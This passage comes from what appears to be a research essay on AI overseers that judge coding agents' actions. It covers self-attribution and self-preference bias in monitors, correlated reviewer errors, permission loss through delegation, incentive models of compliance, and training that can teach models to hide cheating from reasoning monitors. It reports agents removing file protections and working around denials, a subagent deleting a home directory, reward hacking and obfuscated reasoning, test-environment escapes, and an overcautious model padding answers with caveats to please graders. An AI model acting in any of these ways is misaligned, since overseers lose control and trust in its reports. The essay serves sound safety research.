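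Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. When monitors rated insecure patches in a fresh context, their ratings differed by at most about half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt attributed the patch to them, to another model or to nobody. The risk rating fell much more when a patch that the model had really written appeared in its own turn in the conversation.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of labels. Ten newer models rated sets of story elements on a seven-point scale, and the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. But that is only about 7% of the scale's range, not much more than the differences that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. When the judges rated research proposals,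 the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Labels probably matter a little, but much less than the structure of the conversation can.

More reasoning did not consistently change the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, perhaps because it put the model further from the situation in which it wrote the code.

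Not every model showed the bias in every setting. The experiments used short tasks and did not include sessions with many turns, so the results don't show how strong the bias would be in an agent that had been working for hours.

### Why tests on stored examples miss the problem

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions, since they can label the collection once and reuse it. Those actions usually come from people or other models, even when the developer presents them as the monitor's own earlier turns.

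Whether the monitor rates its own work or another model's makes a large difference. When the monitor in the patch experiment rated another model's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that asking the agent to check its own work is as good as using a fresh context.

The developer would probably also set the wrong threshold. Suppose failing stored patches get an average rating of 3 and working ones 7, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A rule that rejects everything below 5 would miss about 2% of the failing patches and wrongly reject about 2% of the working ones. Now suppose the monitor rates its own failing patches 1.5 points higher. The same rule would miss about 31% of them. Raising the threshold to 6.5 would bring misses back to about 2%, but it would also reject about 31% of the working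 patches.

To find the right threshold, a developer has to let the monitor produce actions itself, have it judge them in the format it will use, and check the verdicts. This takes more work than reusing a collection of labeled actions, because each new model's actions need new labels.

Tests on stored examples sometimes do show the bias. Ratings also shifted on 200 stored computer-use scenarios that the monitors had not produced. But on stored essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models were harsher on average when an essay was presented as their own. A test on stored examples can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong, as well as its size.

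### Self-preference is a different problem

Self-preference means a judge favours its own answers, or text that resembles them, over other models' answers. A judge can do this in a fresh context without being told who wrote what. Researchers measure self-attribution bias by showing one judge the same action in two places. They usually measure self-preference by comparing how a judge treats its own work with how it treats other work, or with how other judges treat the same work.

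Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Each model then acted as a judge, ranking all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (the smaller of two Qwen models) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions.

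A judge can rank its own answers highly without being biased. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it best by a wide margin. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rate their own answers more favourably than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

An overseer usually accepts or rejects work rather than ranking it, and a model that favors its own work in rankings may not favor it in those decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. The lower scores may be partly because Terra scores every model harshly.

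*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Twelve judge models predicted whether programs would pass particular tests, and their predictions were compared with the results of running the programs. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict a pass if it had written the program itself than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, so such mistakes were rare, and its ratio was unusually high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and a few judges showed no self-preference. When judges checked whether responses followed simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

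GPT-5 writes better programs, which might make its failures harder to spot, but that difficulty explains only part of the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally difficult to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 wherever there were GPT-5 failures to compare.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong probably has trouble judging answers to it too, so it may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. They therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, this comparison cut Llama 4 Scout's apparent self-preference from 35.3% to 6.5%. Across the experiments they repeated, uncertainty explained an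 average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

Those experiments mostly used older and smaller models. Chae and colleagues also found that self-preference disappeared under blind judging once they controlled for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores more than 80% of the time. Their judges rated models' choices from a fixed list, which contained none of the models' own phrasing. If self-preference depends on style, this design would have removed the effect.

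The earlier measurements therefore probably exaggerate self-preference, but the evidence of it in some current models is hard to dismiss. The cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. A more capable model or better evidence should help if the judge is unsure, but a judge that favours its own way of doing things may need a different model beside it, even if it is very capable.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed here too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this effect after their correction, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit on simple instructions.

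### Relatives and strangers can make the same mistakes

Self-preference may extend to other models in the same family. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from outside the family did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour the other models in their family. Pombal and colleagues excluded the judge's own outputs from their family comparison and still found a bias.

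Related models may also overlook the same faults, even without favouritism. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and a related model reviews it without an outside specification, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself. If the first model misunderstood the task, the reviewer may well misunderstand it in the same way.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of a second overseer. If each overseer misses a share m of harmful actions and r is the correlation between their misses, then

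share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each overseer misses 20% of harmful actions (m = 20%), two independent overseers would both miss 4%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.7, they would both miss about 15%. At 0.97 they would both miss nearly 20%, so the second overseer would catch almost none of the harmful actions the first one missed.

Correlations that high occur when one model judges the same item repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes. Taking five votes instead of one raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

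Even different kinds of judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised judging model. The judges may all have read the instructions too literally, been unaware of the same unwritten conventions, or learned similar habits in training, but the data were not enough to tell these explanations apart.

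In the branch case, two unrelated overseers might both approve the deletion if the policy let agents delete "unused" branches and neither overseer could see that a colleague was about to resume work on the branch. They would need to know about the colleague's plan or have a policy that defines "unused", so replacing either model wouldn't help.

### Codex reviewing Codex

OpenAI's code reviewer is a rare example from real use of the same underlying model both writing and reviewing code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely on its own in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes.

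The lower figure might suggest that the model reviews its own code less well. But people may care less about polishing code they didn't write, or may discard a Codex change and ask for a new one. Codex may also do different work from human programmers, with different kinds of faults.

Edit rates also leave out the faults a reviewer fails to report, which matter most here. If the reviewer were lenient towards its own code, it would tend to report fewer faults. That could even raise the edit rate, because the reviewer might then report only the most obvious ones.

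A separate test came closer to measuring misses. The researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then checked how many the newer reviewer could find. It found more of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its catch rate fell faster on Codex-written code as it was given less computing power. However, the test covers only problems that had already been found, and Codex's faults may be harder to find.

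Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on human-written and Codex-written code, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of code differ. To test whether sharing a model weakens review, researchers could have Codex and an unrelated model of similar skill review the same human-written and Codex-written changes, all with known faults. If only Codex did worse on the Codex-written changes, the shared model would be the likely reason. If both reviewers did equally worse on them, those changes would be harder to review.

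### When another agent's instruction looks like the user's wish

An overseer can also wrongly adopt the agent's assumptions when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches but wants to approve any deletion on the shared server. The main agent tells a subagent to "delete these twelve branches from the server" without mentioning the need for approval. The subagent's overseer treats this instruction as if it came from the user. The instruction is direct and specific, as auto mode's policy requires for risky actions.

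When one agent passes a task to another, each may shorten or reword it, so the final action can carry valid credentials but no longer reflect what the user permitted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "transitive delegation problem".

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

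To measure how limits disappear, Xu and colleagues built 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. In one, the agents had to check and prepare supplier payments but were not allowed to send any until the user approved. Nobody attacked the agents or planted instructions.

A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. When a supervising agent divided the work, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Adding levels also added agents and handoffs, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the rise. Networks of equal agents with no overall supervisor stayed below 1%, but they finished fewer tasks.

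Auto mode's overseer can stop the main agent from delegating work to a subagent. When the subagent returns its results, the overseer reviews everything the subagent did, because it might have started following instructions planted in a file or web page partway through the task. According to Anthropic, a flag from this review only adds a warning to the results. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on them, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done, such as deleting a branch.

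The check at delegation is therefore especially important, because if it lets a misleading instruction through, the subagent's overseer has little reason to question that instruction. Xu and colleagues tested an alternative that compares every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model set-ups and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Narrowing permissions each time one agent passed them to another worked much less well, and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points because it blocked necessary work.

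### Is a fresh context enough?

Moving the action to a fresh context is a good remedy for self-attribution bias. In the patch experiment, it restored an AUROC of 0.99 without changing the model. It takes more computation, though, because an overseer that continues the agent's conversation can reuse what has already been computed.

But a fresh context doesn't guarantee a better review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model reviewed them in the original session or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of comments that matched one. Reviews from the new session scored 28.6% and those from the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

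This is consistent with the patch experiment. The model had not made the planted errors in the course of its own work, and self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges what it has just produced. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed both the session and whether the reviewer saw the request. Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the raw output, and left out one run whose origin was uncertain.

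Adding a different model helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

An outside reviewer also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in those models' knowledge. Most were complaints that a feature or tool didn't exist, often one specific to the model that had written the work.

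A fresh context is not enough for an overseer, and this is clearest when it watches a subagent. Its context can still contain only the main agent's version of what the user wanted. To judge whether the user allowed the deletion, the overseer needs the user's original message, including the request to approve anything deleted from the server.

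## How the watched agent responds to a strict or lenient overseer

When an overseer blocks the deletion of the branches, the agent might leave them alone, ask the user which ones they meant, or look for another way to delete them. The calculations so far have assumed that agents attempt the same number of harmful actions however strict the overseer is. A strict overseer prevents more harm than its catch rate suggests if strictness discourages such attempts, and less if it leads agents to work around the overseer.

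Either effect could matter a great deal. On real overeager actions, auto mode misses 6.6% with its first stage alone and 17% with both stages. If running only the first stage led agents to attempt 2.6 times as many overeager actions, about as many would get through as with both stages.

### When it pays to comply

Suppose an agent gains G by breaking a rule and loses L whenever the overseer rejects its work. If it breaks the rule, it can expect G − catch rate × L. If it complies, the overseer may still reject its work by mistake, so it can expect −false-alarm rate × L. Complying is better when

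(catch rate − false-alarm rate) × L > G

In the branch case, suppose that deleting without asking saves the agent ten minutes and that each rejection delays it by 15. If the overseer catches 90% of unauthorised deletions and never raises a false alarm, deleting without asking brings an average delay of 13.5 minutes, so the agent does better to ask first. If the overseer still catches 90% but also rejects 30% of authorised deletions, asking first brings an average delay of 4.5 minutes. Deleting without asking then adds only nine minutes to the expected delay, less than the ten it saves, so the agent does better to break the rule.

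An overseer that rejects everything gives the agent no reason to comply, and extra suspicion can weaken the incentive well before that point. If an overseer catches 84% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.68. An overseer that catches 98% and wrongly rejects 50% distinguishes harmful from sound actions equally well, but the difference is only 0.48. If the two distributions are equally wide bell curves, the difference is largest when the criterion is 0. This holds whatever the base rate of harmful actions, so the cut-off that best encourages compliance may be far from the one that minimises the total damage from errors.

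For auto mode, the difference is 0.85 with the first stage alone and 0.83 with both stages. If each rejection delays the agent by ten minutes, complying is worthwhile unless a violation would save more than about 8.5 minutes with the first stage alone, or 8.3 minutes with both. The incentive to comply is almost the same, although the first stage alone raises about 20 times as many false alarms.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2000) make this argument about courts in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. They explain that acquitting the guilty weakens deterrence because it lowers the expected punishment for crime, and that punishing the innocent also weakens it because obeying the law becomes less worthwhile.

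Lando (2006) objects, in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, that many wrongful convictions don't lower deterrence. A person can be wrongly convicted of a stranger's burglary whether or not they commit burglaries of their own. Most false alarms in a long session are like this. If an agent takes 100 actions and is tempted to break a rule in only one of them, it faces the same risk of false alarms on the other 99 whether or not it breaks the rule. False alarms weaken the incentive to follow the rule when they fall on the permitted alternative to the forbidden action. In the branch case, that alternative might be asking the user a question, which the overseer doesn't check.

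Courts also differ from a blocking overseer in that a burglar who pays a fine may keep some of the proceeds, while an agent gains nothing from a deletion that never runs. If a block takes away the gain as well, complying is better when

(catch rate − false-alarm rate) × L > (1 − catch rate) × G

In this version, auto mode's first stage alone makes compliance worthwhile for gains of up to about 13 times L, compared with about five times L for both stages, so the stricter setting now gives a clearly stronger incentive to comply. The original formula suits an overseer that flags actions after they have run, when the agent already has the gain.

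Perhaps neither version describes how current agents behave within a session. A fine takes away something a person values, but a block only forces an agent to take extra steps or leave a job unfinished, and this affects its choices only if training has made it act as though those outcomes matter. The agent also has little chance to learn how strict its overseer is. Ten harmful attempts would lead to about eight blocks with both stages of auto mode and about nine with the first stage alone, a difference too small to notice. Anthropic also describes an overeager agent as trying to help. If the agent doesn't realise it is breaking a rule, it isn't weighing the gain against the risk of a block.

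### What an agent does after a denial

When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and, according to Anthropic, an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer way to do the task instead of a way around the block. Codex also gives its agent a reason. In OpenAI's illustration, four of seven denials led to a safer route, which is far too small a sample to establish a rate. However, Trębacz and colleagues report that within OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

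When an overseer gives a reason for blocking an action, the agent can act on it. For example, if the overseer explains that the user never named the branches to be deleted, the agent can ask for their names. But the agent could also use the explanation to disguise the same deletion. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and to make such attempts less likely, Codex stops the session after repeated denials. They don't report how often such attempts happen.

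Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in a session serve the same purpose. Suppose an agent keeps attempting something harmful, and auto mode has an independent 83% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that at least one attempt gets through would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. With only the stricter first stage, the figures would be 19% and 74%. A limit on attempts therefore matters more when the overseer is lenient.

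Real attempts are not independent, because an overseer that has rejected one deletion will probably reject a near copy of it. These figures are therefore too high for an agent that keeps repeating the same attempt. They are more realistic for an agent that tries something different each time.

The limit of three blocks in a row should rarely stop sound work by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block three particular sound actions in a row about once in 16 million times. With the first stage alone, this would happen about once in 1,600 times. But false alarms probably cluster, because an overseer that has misunderstood what the user authorised may block every way of carrying out the request. The agent could then reach the limit within minutes.

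Anthropic uses a much stricter rule for its security tests. After the incidents of July 2026, it introduced a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. A single flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This rule would make most programming work impossible, but in a security test a false alarm wastes only one run, while a miss could let a model attack someone else's systems.

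### Working around a restriction

Some agents treat a restriction as a fault to repair. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one off partway. An AI model then played the user and the computer while the agent under test continued the work. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file, but the computer refused because the file was read-only. The three agents tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, each tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions.

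The agents often described this as routine maintenance. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that the file was deliberately protected, removed the protection, and continued for another sixty messages without restoring it or mentioning it again. In another, Kimi K3 tried six methods.

A read-only error doesn't show who protected the file or why, so an agent could reasonably take it for a mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule that forbade agents to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then decided it needed to work around it. In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file.

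With only 100 sessions per agent, the true rate for the two that stopped could be as high as about 4%, and Kimi K3's could be between about 8% and 21%. Another AI model decided whether each agent had tried to get around the protection. A person checked ten of these verdicts, agreed with eight, and couldn't settle the other two because the transcripts were unclear.

The result suggests that a denial should make clear that the restriction is intentional. Anthropic similarly advises evaluators running security tests to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds a working connection can dismiss the second sentence as a mistake, but the first still applies.

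However, Lim and Neo's agents had the rule before they met the restriction, and a technical barrier stopped them, not an overseer's judgment of a particular action. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an explanation works when it is given with the denial.

Agents also respond differently to different restrictions. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the system rejected the agent's own login while a colleague's was available in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of sessions. This may overstate their caution, because in some sessions the agent never came across the file.

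Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes restrictions that failed to stop its models on real websites. Two of its four categories of conduct involve getting around a limit. Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee in one, and bypassed the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages in the other. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins during security tests. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. That removes some opportunities for this conduct but doesn't change how the models respond to a restriction.

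Recognising that an action could cause harm doesn't always stop a model from taking it. Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the break-ins to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. However, in some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop the task, and they never tried to conceal what they had done.

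### Permitted alternatives can be expensive

Agents often have legitimate reasons to carry on after a block. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 agents worked under security restrictions like those companies use. They gave the agents 89 programming and system-administration tasks at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agents had full control of the computer. At the second, they lost administrator rights. The third also limited them to a fixed list of websites and let them write to only a few folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when a command failed.

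The table shows how the attempts ended on the 82 tasks that the researchers showed were still possible at the strictest level. It excludes a small number of attempts that ended in technical errors.

| Outcome | Full control | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
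| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The restrictions made agents fail more often, but almost never made them give up sooner. Some were very persistent, and in attempts where the network restriction blocked something, it did so 10.5 times on average.

This persistence affected the agents differently. At the strictest level, across all 89 tasks, the success rate of xAI's Grok 4.5 fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. Each agent tried each task only three times per level, so small differences between agents mean little.

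To find out where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the typical cost on both tasks. Nearly all of the increase came from the agent building alternatives to whatever was blocked, such as compiling a tool from its source code or finding substitute data. The agent's success rate held steady on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, where failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones.

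These were mostly permitted alternatives, because the agent stayed within limits it could not change. They show that a false alarm can waste much more work than the single retry in Anthropic's account. An agent that loses access to a convenient tool may spend the rest of the session building a replacement, which may not work. A developer who counts every false alarm as one retry could therefore make the overseer too strict.

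The results also show that counting the agents that continue after a denial isn't enough to judge their response. If an overseer blocks a batch deletion of branches, one agent might take the safer option of deleting only the branches the user names, while another might delete the whole batch by a different method. Both would count as having continued, so an evaluator also has to check whether the agent achieved the result the overseer had refused to allow.

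### When verdicts shape training

Within a session, a block changes only the agent's context, and its effect normally ends with the session. In training, a verdict can change the model itself. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the agent understands why it received a reward, so the incentive model fits training better.

Suppose a grader withholds the reward from any work it rejects. Training then favours honest work over cheating when

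honest success rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) > apparent success rate from cheating × (1 − catch rate)

If honest work solves 40% of the tasks and cheating appears to solve 80%, a grader with no false alarms has to catch more than half of the cheating for honesty to earn more reward. If it wrongly rejects half of the honest solutions, it has to catch more than three-quarters. The catch rate for well-hidden cheating matters most, because a grader that catches every obvious case but few hidden ones will teach the model to hide its cheating.

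Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this problem in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. A second model monitored its reasoning and was good at noticing when it intended to cheat. When the researchers also penalised the first model for revealing this intention in its reasoning, it kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out, so the monitor missed most of the cheating. The researchers advised developers not to train directly against what a model writes in its reasoning.

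Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training on the final output alone can also make reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking outputs may start to produce innocent-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning may also make an innocent-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper presents two changes to training that reduced these effects.

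Developers can also train on reasoning by accident. By spring 2026, Anthropic had found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this. It stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them, and added safeguards to prevent a repeat. Its account doesn't include a measurement of how the accident affected the models' reasoning.

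The classifier that ends a security test after one flag would create a similar risk in training. If an escape attempt earns no reward when the classifier flags it, training may favour attempts that the classifier misses. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion, but doesn't say how.

Training with a grader that misses cheating can cause worse problems later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved to the same degree. Another AI model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so the experiment may not predict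 exactly how the agent would behave on real systems. But it suggests that an agent rewarded for undetected cheating can come to treat a later overseer as another obstacle.

Over-sensitive graders carry a different risk, which is that they make the agent overcautious. OpenAI warns about overcaution in its account of its code reviewer. An agent trained with such a grader might ask for confirmation even before deleting branches the user had listed by name, adding to the prompts that users approve without much thought.

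Anthropic saw a related effect while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model earned a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had learned to look careful to a grader without necessarily working more carefully. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

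### Does strictness itself change what agents do?

None of these studies varied how readily an overseer rejects an agent's actions while keeping the overseer's skill, rules and explanations the same. Lim and Neo added a written rule, Davidovich and colleagues changed what the agent could do on the computer, and Anthropic's training experiment changed whether a model could earn rewards by cheating. Changing only how readily the overseer rejects actions might have quite different effects.

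The closest evidence comes from the experiment with three levels of restriction. As the limits tightened, more agents ran out of time, but the share that stopped early barely changed. If agents respond to an overseer in the same way, a stricter one would mostly make them search more for alternatives. But a computer's restrictions are consistent, and an agent can learn them. An overseer may allow an action once and reject a similar one a minute later, which could encourage the agent to keep trying.

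Over-blocking might also cause some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm that a security test is solvable before running it, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do so, and may leave the permitted area. A false alarm can have the same effect if it blocks the only permitted way to finish, because an agent that keeps going then has only forbidden options. This observation comes from security tests, which reward persistence in getting past obstacles, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work.

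The incentive model predicts the opposite effect for a moderate increase in strictness, at least when a block removes the gain. The size of either effect is unknown. The clearest change in conduct came from Lim and Neo's written rule, which stopped two agents completely. Making the existing rules clearer therefore seems a better first step than lowering the overseer's cut-off, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

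Researchers could measure the effect of strictness by giving the same agent the same tasks under overseers with different thresholds for blocking an action. They would need to count all the harmful actions the agent attempts, including those that are blocked, and record whether it responds to each block by stopping, asking the user, finding a permitted alternative or working around it. They should also report responses to correct and mistaken blocks separately, since an agent that accepts a correct block may still try to get around a mistaken one.

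Such an experiment would need about 140 blocks at each setting to reliably detect a rise in workarounds from 13% to 26%. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, ordinary work would produce 140 false alarms only after about 35,000 sound actions. Researchers could get that many much faster by blocking sound actions at random, which would also prevent differences between the blocked actions from distorting the comparison. To test deterrence, they would have to tell some of the agents how strict the overseer is, because an agent can't respond to an error rate it doesn't know.
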